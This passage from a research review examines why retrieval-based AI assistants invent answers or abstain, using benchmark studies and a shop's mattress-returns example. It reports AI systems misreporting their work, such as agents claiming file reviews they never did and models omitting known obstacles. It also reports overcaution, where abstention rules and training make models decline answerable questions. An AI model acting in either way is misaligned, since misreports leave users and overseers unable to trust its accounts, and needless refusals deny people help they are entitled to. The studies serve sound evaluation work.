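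Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's equivalent, the constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. A model that relies on character has less need for a rule covering each case, but its behavior in unforeseen cases is harder to predict from the document.

Publishing guidance does not ensure that models follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

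*SpecEval*, an audit by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), measured how often models followed their developers' guidance. It used test prompts written for each statement in the developers' documents, and each developer's own models judged the replies. Anthropic's models complied about 82% of the time and OpenAI's about 76%. Both the models and the documents have since changed.

The audit also found a gap in OpenAI's guidance. One statement told models to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. The judging models marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the statement's wording and the judging models' overly narrow reading of it. A retailer therefore cannot rely on a developer's general guidance to cover everything its own instructions leave out, because that guidance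 also has gaps.

### Separating a missing rule from missing information

The best-controlled test of this view would change only whether the system prompt contains a topic rule, keeping the model, the question and the retrieved passages the same. Lee changed the scene instead. Choi and colleagues changed the policy information available to the model, but they scored whether it took the right action, not whether it made up an answer.

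If the rule added in such a test stated the returns period for mattresses, a fall in invented answers would show only that the model can use a fact it has been given. A better rule would send all mattress questions to the staff, which tells the model what to do without giving it the missing fact. The researchers could then also ask about garden furniture, which neither the documents nor the new rule covers.

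If the model stopped inventing answers about mattresses but kept inventing them about garden furniture, the cause would be the lack of a rule for each topic, as this view supposes. If it stopped for both, the new rule would have worked as a general reminder to be careful, much like the one-sentence abstention rule in Mohammadi's pilot. If it kept inventing answers about mattresses despite the rule, the cause would have to be something other than a gap in the instructions. Gemini's product already suggests that this can happen, since it kept answering uncovered questions despite an instruction to decline.

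## How much an explicit instruction to abstain changes

Most of the available experiments add a general rule to abstain, not a rule about a single topic. If the model then gives fewer unsupported answers, the rule might have filled a gap in the instructions, discouraged guessing or strengthened a signal already present in the model. Cases where a model has the rule and still answers, as Gemini's product did, are more informative because a missing instruction can't be the cause.

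### The same questions with four kinds of evidence

The closest comparison comes from *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, an August 2026 study by Yohanes Setiawan of Georgia Tech. Its benchmark, GRAB-RAG, repeats each question with different passages, so a change in behaviour must come from the passages. Half of the 1,000 questions are from Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple factual questions, and half are from HotpotQA, where an answer usually depends on facts from two passages. Each prompt has five passages, in one of four conditions:

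- **Supportive.** All five passages belong to the question and support the answer. Each question has only one or two such passages, so they repeat.
- **Degraded.** Three passages support the answer. The other two ranked highly in the search but lack it.
- **Missing.** All five ranked highly but lack the answer.
- **Misleading.** One passage originally supported the answer, but software has replaced the true answer with a false one. The other four lack any answer.

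In one misleading passage, Jaime Jarrín takes office as the 14th President of India in place of Ram Nath Kovind. The software could make a clean replacement for only 532 of the questions, and these were easier than average.

A model should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the others. Setiawan tested three small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with five abstention policies. The baseline prompt told the model to answer "using ONLY the provided context". The second policy added an instruction to abstain "if the context does not contain enough information to answer the question". The third also told the model to reason about whether the context was sufficient before deciding.

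The last two policies also used the model's parametric knowledge as a check. The model answered the question a second time without any passages. If it was confident in this second answer, one policy abstained when the two answers differed, and the other abstained when a separate model judged that a passage contradicted the second answer.

The table shows the share of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two question sets. The averages for missing evidence are calculated from the published results for each model.

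| Policy | Supportive | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the context | 91.7% | 91.4% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| The same, plus an abstention rule | 79.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 78.5% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 37.8% |
| Compare with the answer from memory | 33.4% | 32.9% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| Check passages against the answer from memory | 54.7% | 41.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

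When the evidence was missing, the baseline answer rate was already 3.6% or lower in five of the six combinations of model and question set, so the abstention rule had little room to reduce it. In the sixth, Phi on Natural Questions, the rule reduced the rate from 26.7% to 1.0%.

The baseline already restricted the model to the context and required every reply to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain". This gave the model a way to decline, so the baseline did not truly test having no rule. In Mohammadi's pilot, where the baseline had no instruction on how to use the text, the models made unsupported claims on most of the uncovered parts. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but restricting the model to the documents and giving it a way to decline may prevent many of the unsupported claims even without an explicit rule to abstain.

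### The answers a rule costs

The rule also stopped models from answering some questions that the passages did cover. With supportive passages, the average answer rate fell from 91.7% to 79.3%. Phi accounts for about three-quarters of that drop. Its rate fell from 89.0% to 56.2% on Natural Questions and from 85.4% to 63.0% on HotpotQA, while the rates for Llama and Qwen fell by 1 to 8 points. Phi also changed most when the evidence was missing, so the rule seems to have made it more cautious overall.

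Across the three models, 378 answers to well-supported questions turned into abstentions. Setiawan counts 205 of these (54%) as already wrong because they did not exactly match the expected answer. But only 71 of the 205 had no words in common with it, such as "Tom Kane" instead of "Frank Oz" for the actor who played Yoda. The other 134 shared some words with the expected answer, and some may have been correct but worded differently. So at least 46% of the 378 answers were right, and the share could be as high as 81%.

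Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how many questions fall outside the documents. Suppose 10 of every 100 customers ask about something the retailer's documents don't cover. At Phi's rates on Natural Questions, the rule would prevent two or three unsupported answers and cause about 30 needless abstentions on questions the documents do cover. It would be worthwhile only if one unsupported answer did at least as much harm as about 11 needless abstentions. An invented refund policy might do that much harm, but a wrong opening time probably would not. The rule would be easier to justify for a model that answered more of the uncovered questions without it, or abstained on fewer of the covered ones with it.

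Asking the model to reason first made this tradeoff slightly worse. Setiawan took the questions each model had answered correctly under the plain abstention rule when given supportive passages, and measured how often the model abstained on them when the passages were degraded. Models abstained 2.2% of the time with the baseline prompt, 8.7% with the abstention rule and 11.5% with reasoning.

### Why the rule misses false evidence

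When the passage was misleading, the abstention rule lowered the answer rate only from 58.2% to 41.6%. When models given the rule still answered, 63% of their answers repeated the planted falsehood and 3% were correct.

Under the rule, the model should abstain if the context doesn't contain enough information to answer. A passage stating that Jaime Jarrín became President of India contains enough to answer who the president is, and it is also sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. A model that replies "Jaime Jarrín" has therefore followed its instructions. To abstain, it would have to judge whether the passage is true, and the other four passages don't help because they don't mention the answer.

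Such a reply is wrong but supported, so GRAB-RAG's misleading condition tests a different failure from the mattress answer. The retailer would see this failure if it had ended its 14-day trial but the search returned only the old help article about it. An assistant that repeated the old offer would still be following its abstention rule.

Since these passages were sufficient, it is less clear why the rule made models answer less often. General caution probably explains part of it, as the rule also reduced answers to well-supported questions. Thin evidence may explain more, since the misleading prompts had one passage with an answer and four without, while the supportive prompts had five supporting passages. GRAB-RAG has no condition that puts one true passage among four without an answer, so it cannot show how often models abstained because the answer looked false.

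With the abstention rule, the models answered an average of 63% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that replacing a name in HotpotQA often breaks the link between two facts, which a model can detect without having the correct fact. Some replacements were also absurd, such as one that made the Samuel Adams Brewery Indonesia's opponent. An audit of 200 edited passages found 26 with absurd replacements, and leaving them out did not change the main result.

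The two policies that used the model's memory caught many more falsehoods, reducing answers to 13.3% and 14.0%, but they also discarded many of the models' correct answers. The problem was the memory, since the models correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the misleading condition when they had no passages. When Setiawan gave the contradiction check the true answer in place of Llama's guess, which is impossible in a live system, needless abstentions on Natural Questions fell from 30.5% to 1.1% with supportive passages.

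A memory check, which compares the model's answer with the one it gives without the documents, would not help the retailer much either, because the model never learned the shop's policy. If the model declined to answer without the documents, the check would keep the answer from the passage. This happened with Phi on HotpotQA, where Phi declined 95% of the questions when it had no passages, and the check reduced misleading answers only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

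### An instruction compared with a gate

A developer can also enforce abstention from outside the model, with software that blocks weak answers. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction, a gate of this kind and the two together. The gate calculates a support deficit:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the share of three sampled replies that agree. P measures how closely the reply to a reworded question overlaps with the original reply. C is the share of the reply's content words that appear in the supplied text. All three run from 0 to 1. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55, which happens when A, P and C add up to less than 1.35.

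The test had 50 questions, ten in each of five groups: answerable questions, unanswerable questions, questions with conflicting sources, questions with related passages that lacked the answer, and unanswerable questions with pressure to reply confidently. The table gives the share of questions on which each model gave an answer it should not have.

| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
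| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Hintsanen concludes that neither the instruction nor the gate is enough alone. For the two GPT-4o models, though, adding the gate changed nothing, because the instruction had already removed every unsupported answer. With the instruction, each of these models needlessly abstained on one of the ten answerable questions, whether or not the gate was added. The gate alone caused no needless abstentions.

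The gate was more useful with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. In a second test, Hintsanen asked 100 questions without any supporting text and counted every answer as a failure. Without the instruction or the gate, no model abstained. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62 questions. With the gate alone, it abstained on all 100.

A gate built on these measures would probably let the mattress answer through. Suppose the model consistently replies "30 days" (A = 1), gives a similar reply when the question is reworded (P = 0.8), and takes 60% of its words from the returns policy (C = 0.6). The deficit is then 1 − 2.4/3 = 0.2, well below the limit. The bed linen rule makes the wrong answer both stable and similar to the source. Hintsanen's results on ten questions with related passages are consistent with this, although the sample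 is very small. GPT-4o mini answered three of the questions with neither the gate nor the instruction, two with the gate, and none with the instruction.

### Declining for the right reason

The mattress customer also needs to know why the assistant cannot answer. She needs someone to tell her the rule if the policy omits mattresses, or which page applies if two pages disagree.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can distinguish such cases. Its single-document test started with 100 questions that leading models had answered correctly. Language models then introduced six kinds of flaw into the questions or passages: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail (such as asking for a city's average income when the passage gives only two people's salaries), and a request for an opinion that facts cannot settle.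 The mildest flaws still left the question answerable. The prompt told the tested models to answer or give the refusal code for the relevant flaw.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the 1,600 single-document cases, giving the right refusal code in 73.0% of those where it should have refused. DeepSeek-R1 did best on a second set of about 1,500 multi-document cases, with 47.4%. These figures understate how often the models refused, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure.

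In single-document cases, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time when it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable cases. When it was right to refuse, it often gave the wrong reason, which shows that a model can detect a flaw without understanding it. Across models, those that missed fewer refusals generally refused more answerable cases, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two rates.

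Missing information was among the easiest flaws for models to identify, which suggests an assistant could notice when a policy doesn't cover mattresses. But models also used the "missing information" code as a catch-all, choosing it for a quarter of all single-document responses. An assistant with the same habit could tell the customer that the policy doesn't mention mattresses when two pages give conflicting rules about them. She would then have no reason to ask which page was current.

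### Models that ignore their stated scope

A shop's instructions usually limit the assistant's subject matter as well as its evidence. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave models the roles of 21 specialised assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each system prompt listed what the assistant should and should not do and supplied a reply for out-of-scope questions. The researchers first asked plain off-topic questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, then the same questions disguised to look relevant to the assistant's job.

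Several models often answered questions they had been instructed to decline. Llama 3.3 70B declined 69.7% of the plain off-topic questions and 4.2% of the disguised ones, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B declined 25.5% and 1.6%. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined at least 95% of both kinds, but Claude 3.5 Haiku declined only 7.9% of the plain ones. All of these models have since been superseded.

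These failures suggest that missing instructions are not the whole explanation, since the prompt contained the rule, with examples. They don't measure how well models recognise missing knowledge, because a model may well know the answer to an exam question. A scope rule would not prevent an answer to the mattress question either, because the shop's assistant is meant to discuss returns.

Lei and colleagues also tried ending each user's message with a reminder for the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and respond appropriately. The table shows English results with and without this reminder.

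| Model | Answered in-scope questions | Declined plain off-topic questions | Declined disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 69.7% → 98.4% | 4.2% → 85.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 84.6% → 86.2% | 81.9% → 99.8% | 24.0% → 96.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% → 98.2% | 98.4% → 99.3% | 63.4% → 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% → 56.6% | 98.9% → 100% | 37.3% → 93.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% → 37.1% | 94.2% → 97.4% | 18.2% → 69.3% |

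For Llama, one added sentence fixed most of the failure with almost no downside. Llama could evidently apply the rule, but the rule's original position in the prompt was not enough to make it do so reliably. The same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decline more than 40% of legitimate questions, so developers cannot assume that a prompt that works well on one model will work well on another.

A single lapse can also make a model less likely to follow the instruction for the rest of a conversation. As a human resources helper, Llama 3.3 70B at first declined 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered one disguised off-topic question.

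### Frontier models and unreported obstacles

Evidence on the newest models comes mainly from agents that do longer tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models did not mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

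The models evidently had the relevant information in these cases. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that both were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This fits the view that models detect a gap but fail to act on it, and suggests that an instruction can help even the strongest models. But failing to report a missing file differs from inventing a returns policy, and neither test measures how often GPT-6.2 would invent one.

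Models other than OpenAI's do this too. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some of the assigned files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs it did not tell the user. The agent missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with these misleading reports as in runs where it opened every file. A retrieval assistant that runs its own searches could similarly tell a customer that the shop has no mattress policy after opening only some of the relevant pages.

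### Two wordings for the retailer

The retailer could write its abstention rule in general terms, much as Setiawan did, or spell out what counts as support:

- **General wording.** "If the documents do not contain enough information to answer, say so and refer the customer to staff."
- **Specific wording.** "State a policy only if a document applies it to the customer's product. If none does, say that the policy does not mention that product and refer the customer to staff."

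With the general wording, most models should abstain when the search returns only delivery pages and other text that plainly lacks an answer. The missing-evidence results in GRAB-RAG, Mohammadi's pilot and Hintsanen's test all support this, although Gemini's product shows that the instruction can fail. A model is more likely to answer wrongly when the passages include the bed linen rule. It may judge "30 days" to be enough information because the wording does not tell it to check which product the number applies to.

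The specific wording addresses that mistake directly, so it should do better on the mattress question, but none of these experiments tested such a rule. The closest was Setiawan's instruction to reason about sufficiency first, which brought only small gains. The specific wording might help more because it names the detail to check, while Setiawan's instruction didn't specify what counted as sufficient.

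An explicit instruction to abstain would probably also cause more needless abstentions. Suppose a customer asks about returning a pillowcase. The policy's bed linen rule covers it, but the policy never uses the word "pillowcase", so a cautious model might decline to answer. The retailer could reduce this risk by adding that a rule for a category applies to every product in it. It would still need to test the wording on the model it plans to deploy, using both questions its documents answer and questions they don't.

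Neither wording would help with the old help article about the 14-day trial, which satisfies both rules because it names mattresses and gives a number of days. The retailer would have to remove the article from the collection or give the assistant a topic rule that overrides it.

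## Whether larger models, longer reasoning or more searching help

If an abstention rule isn't reliable enough, the retailer could rent a larger model, let the model reason for longer, or let it search the documents again. These measures should reduce unsupported answers if the cause is that the model lacks knowledge. But if the cause is how models decide whether to answer, a model could learn many more facts and still guess just as often when it doesn't know something.

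To test whether a larger model or a longer search helps, researchers need questions that neither could answer. Thakur and colleagues built DeclineCraft, the *Minecraft* benchmark with the copper horse armor question, to provide them.

### How DeclineCraft separates knowledge from abstention

The researchers divided the game's wiki by date. The assistant can search 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Another 170 pages, all created after that date, supply facts that it cannot find. Software and a language model produced each question in four steps:

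1. Write a short scene about a player, based on three random passages from the older pages.
2. Find passages similar to the scene and pick one of the five closest. The search covers the older pages for an answerable question and the newer pages for an unanswerable one.
3. Pick a fact from that passage that the scene's source passages lack. For an unanswerable question, the fact must instead be missing from the three most similar older passages.
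4. Write a question whose answer is that fact, and add it to the scene.

A second model checked every question against the older pages. The researchers also reviewed the unanswerable questions by hand and replaced 21 malformed ones, such as one about a monster wielding a sword it can't hold in the game. The final set had 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. With item names removed, a classifier using only the words scored 0.57 at telling the two kinds apart, where 0.5 is chance, so the phrasing reveals little about whether a question is answerable.

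Some models might have read the newer pages in training, so the researchers also asked the unanswerable questions without documents. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ends before any of those pages existed, scored 19.8%, probably by guessing from older game rules. No other model scored higher, so there was no sign that any had learned the answers in training.

A judge model labels each reply as an abstention, a premise denial or an answer. Correct abstention is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model replies that it lacks the information. A premise denial does not count, even when the reply first states that the documents lack the answer. Accuracy is the average score on the answerable questions, where a correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one scores 0.5, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. The judge's labels matched the majority label of three people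 on 96% of a sample of 70 replies to unanswerable questions.

The study covers 27 models. Thirteen can run with or without "thinking" (writing out their reasoning before they reply), so there are 40 configurations.

### One search helps, but further searches hurt

The table gives averages over the 40 configurations. The unsupported answers are what remains after subtracting abstentions and premise denials.

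| | No documents | One search | Up to two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: unsupported answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations. The search could not have found the missing facts, so it must have made the gap easier to detect or report. For example, a retrieved list of every horse armor except copper is fairly strong evidence that the documents don't cover copper horse armor. The prompts also differed, because the abstention rule required the reply that "the provided context does not contain the answer" when the model had documents, and that it did not know when it had none. Models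 may produce the first reply more readily, and the experiment did not separate this from the effect of the passages.

In the version with more searching, the model reads the first five passages and judges whether they are enough. If not, it writes up to five follow-up questions, which the system runs as new searches. It can do this twice before it answers from everything it has collected. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 configurations and rose significantly in none, while accuracy rose by less than a point.

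One question is about the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. The creature has twelve archetypes, determined by the block it absorbs. Without documents, GPT-OSS 120B made up three. After one search, it abstained because the passages did not mention the creature. Further searches returned a page on the Magma Cube, an older creature. The model then replied that the Magma Cube was "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'" and listed its three sizes.

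When the requested item is missing from the documents, the closest match to a follow-up search is often a familiar item with a similar name and the same kind of detail. The model then has a complete answer to a slightly different question, which it can give by treating the two items as the same. In the mattress case, a follow-up search about returning bedding would find the bed linen rule.

The Sulfur Cube is one example, and the average fall could have other causes. To test how much extra text alone matters, Thakur and colleagues gave 11 models ten passages instead of five from a single search. Average correct abstention fell from 56.8% to 51.7%, compared with 44.9% when the models searched repeatedly. Extra text probably explains part of the fall, but repeated searching can collect more than ten passages, and it also requires the model to assess whether they are sufficient, though not whether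 it should answer at all.

Better search software did not increase correct abstention either. For 12 models, the researchers added a step that rewrites the query and another that reorders the results by relevance. On average, correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 49.8%, while accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. Abstention fell in all 12 models, though in most of them the drop was too small to be significant. Plain keyword search produced the most abstentions, at 59.4%, but less accurate answers. This pattern fits the view that closely related passages prompt models to answer, since software that ranks passages by relevance also finds closer matches when the documents don't contain the answer.

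More searching had little chance to improve accuracy here because the first search already found the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions. It could help more in a collection where the first search often misses the source passage.

### Larger and newer models

Thakur and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models with one search and found that larger models answered more questions correctly but were not measurably better at abstaining when they couldn't answer. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two rankings are unrelated, was +0.60 between size and accuracy. Between size and correct abstention it was −0.24, which is not statistically significant.

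With 20 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.44 would not have reached significance, so the test could have missed a modest effect of size. Within families, larger models sometimes did better and sometimes worse. Google's Gemma 3 rose from 56.7% correct abstention at 4 billion parameters to 71.3% at 27 billion. With thinking on, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 62.9% at 4 billion parameters and 58.0% at 235 billion. The differences between families were much larger: Gemma 4 31B reached 83.3% without thinking, while Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, reached 13.0%.

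In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had reported much the same for an older generation of models. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Average abstention hardly differed between the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

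Newer models did no better in DeclineCraft. The correlation between release month and correct abstention was −0.16 across all 27 models, again not significant.

### Longer reasoning

In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from, even though reasoning gives a model room to compare what a question needs with what it has. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more mathematics problems, but its abstention on problems with missing information either did not improve or got worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

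The reasoning text often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* reports that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to abstain. Both results support the view that models detect a gap but don't act on it. AbstentionBench also points to training as a possible reason. Tülu 3 is an open model family whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. As the scoring view would predict, abstention fell after the final stage, which was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

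DeclineCraft allows a cleaner comparison because it tests 13 models with thinking on and off, using the same weights in both modes. Without documents, thinking lowered the rate of correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. The fall was significant for eight models, and no model improved significantly. In more than half of the lost abstentions, the model denied the question's premise instead, and in the rest it gave an answer.

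With one search, the average effect of turning thinking on almost disappeared (−0.9 points) because gains in some models offset losses in others. The six Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points on average, and the other seven lost 11.6. Qwen3 8B rose from 35.0% to 63.4%, mostly by abstaining on questions it had previously answered, while Gemma 4 31B fell from 83.3% to 65.0%. A developer therefore can't assume that thinking will make an assistant either more or less cautious.

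### If premise denials counted as abstentions

Some of these findings depend on treating premise denials as failures. Thakur and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more lenient rule that counts these denials as abstentions.

| | Premise denials count as failures | Premise denials count as abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one search | 17.1% → 56.4% | 49.5% → 70.2% |
| Effect of further searches | 56.4% → 46.4% | 70.2% → 63.9% |
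| Correlation with release month | −0.16 | +0.47 |
| Effect of thinking, no documents | −14 points | +1.9 points |

The results on searching hold under both rules. Under the lenient rule, the harm from thinking without documents disappears, and newer models look better than older ones. For example, after one search, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models correctly abstained on 35.1% of the unanswerable questions under the stricter rule, compared with 69.7% for Cohere's Command A. Under the lenient rule, the Qwen3.5 models score 73.9% and Command A scores 72.0%.

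Newer models seem more likely to react to an unfamiliar item, but many generate answers that deny it exists. For the retailer this is only a partial improvement, because the customer gets no invented returns period but still gets a false statement. These denials may also be easier to fix than guesses. The prompts did not warn that the game might contain items newer than the model's training data, and Thakur and colleagues did not test whether adding this warning would reduce denials.

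### Models fine-tuned to abstain

Developers can train a model directly to abstain if size and reasoning don't teach it when to do so. Thakur and colleagues tested three small models trained this way, with one search. Trust-Align 3B and 7B were trained to answer only from retrieved documents. Abstain-R1 3B was trained with reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and name the missing information. All three started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

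| Model | Correct abstention, before → after | Answerable questions attempted after training | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | 43.6% | 49.1% → 22.7% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 35.7% → 87.7% | 73.1% | 49.1% → 44.9% |

The training made the models abstain much more, including on questions they should have answered. Trust-Align 3B declined 56.4% of the answerable questions, although the search had found the source passage for most of them. On the questions it attempted, it was about as accurate as before.

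Abstain-R1 remained more useful, but much of its gain came from its prompt. When the researchers gave that prompt to the untrained model, it correctly abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking off, matched Abstain-R1's 87.7% rate of correct abstention and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions. None of the three trained models offered a clearly better trade-off between abstaining and answering than other models already did.

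The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align because DeclineCraft accepts answers from the model's memory, which Trust-Align's training discourages. That training also suits a shop's assistant better, since the model has no memory of the shop's policy.

Telling ordinary models to use only the documents has a similar effect. Thakur and colleagues tested six open-weight models in nine configurations with the RefusalBench prompt, which contains such an instruction, and gave them one passage per question. The models declined 93% to 99% of unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of answerable ones. With DeclineCraft's own prompt, which allows answers from memory, they declined only 5% to 19% of answerable questions.

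Not all of those extra refusals were mistakes. The single passage was the source of the answer for only 46% of the answerable questions, so a model that obeyed the instruction would have had to decline many of the others. The instruction prevents correct answers when the model could fill the gaps in a weak search from memory, but it has no such drawback for the mattress question.

### From one game's wiki to other subjects

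DeclineCraft uses a single, well-maintained wiki with a dated record of every change, so it cannot show how often models would abstain on a company's files, which may contain errors, duplicates and undated drafts. Models have also learned a good deal about *Minecraft* in training, but nothing about a private returns policy. Substitution could be less common with private documents, because the model has fewer familiar items in memory, or more common, because the model depends more on whatever the search returns.

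The comparisons between one search and several are more likely to apply to other systems than the percentages are, because each model answered the same questions both ways. But every search used passages of the same size, and most used the same embedding model. The study also left out the largest commercial models, testing only smaller or cheaper closed models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

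### Current frontier models, tested from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test that covers the newest models but gives them no documents. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. All four authors work for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The test's net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves abstentions neutral, much as the scoring view recommends.

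The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which has a narrower meaning than the name suggests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, defines it as

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it can be high even when few of the model's replies are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67 at maximum effort. Those two figures imply that about 12% of all its replies were wrong and 9% were partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate would then be about 12/21, or 57%.

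Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates in the current standings, both at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than either, but when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one far more often.

A model does not need to be large or have much knowledge to get a low rate, and one that abstained on every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate in the current standings, at 8%. In its September standings, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest, at 1%.

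A developer can also change the rate without changing much else. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. The newer model mostly differed in what it did when it lacked an answer, and the drop is hard to explain as a gain in knowledge.

These rates don't measure how the same models would behave with passages in the prompt. In DeclineCraft, Gemini 3 Flash correctly abstained on 3.7% of the unanswerable questions when it relied on memory and on 71.3% after one search. Yet Google's retrieval product, which runs on the same model, almost never abstained in Do Rosario and colleagues' test when its documents did not cover the question. That test concerned public facts and used different search software. A retailer choosing a model would therefore learn more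 from testing its own assistant on 50 unanswerable questions than from either ranking.

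## Why an unsupported answer still comes with a citation

If the retailer ran such a test, most of the wrong answers would probably include a link. In Do Rosario and colleagues' study, nearly all the wrong answers had retrieved sources attached. Models that can search cite sources almost by default. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) put 11,200 queries to ten of them, from five companies, with a system prompt that set no format or number for citations. Only 7.2% of the 112,000 replies had no citation, and the average reply had about 11. A link is therefore weak evidence that the model found an answer.

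### Three ways a citation can fail

| Failure | In the mattress case | Does retrieval prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The link is to a mattress returns page that the shop never had | Yes, if the software allows links only to retrieved passages |
| The source exists but does not support the claim | The link is to the returns policy, where the 30-day rule is for bed linen | No |
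| The source supports the claim, but the model did not use it | The policy does allow 30 days for mattresses, but the model wrote "30 days" from what it had learned about other shops | No |

A model with a search tool can still invent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that commercial models and research agents cited. Between 3% and 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and had probably never existed. Research agents invented addresses at higher rates than models with ordinary search. When models could use a tool that tests links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. More simply, the retailer could have the model write only a passage number and let software turn that number into a link.

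Neither method checks whether the cited page supports the sentence. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The tracker lists only errors that came to light, so it can't be used to calculate how often they occur in court filings.

Demir also tested what models do when the correct option is missing. Each question showed part of a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) blanked out. The model had to choose the missing description from five options or answer "none". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none". Six language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions.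 The models used minimal reasoning and had no documents to search, but the result resembles the bed linen error, in which a model picks the closest match.

### Correct and faithful citations

A model can also attach a source that does support its answer without having used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, introduced the term "post-rationalisation" for citations that a model fits to an answer it already had. Researchers had mostly tested whether citations were correct, meaning that the source supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues argue that a citation should also be faithful. A citation of document a for statement s is faithful if

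- a is among the retrieved documents,
- a supports s, and
- a had a causal effect on the model's writing s.

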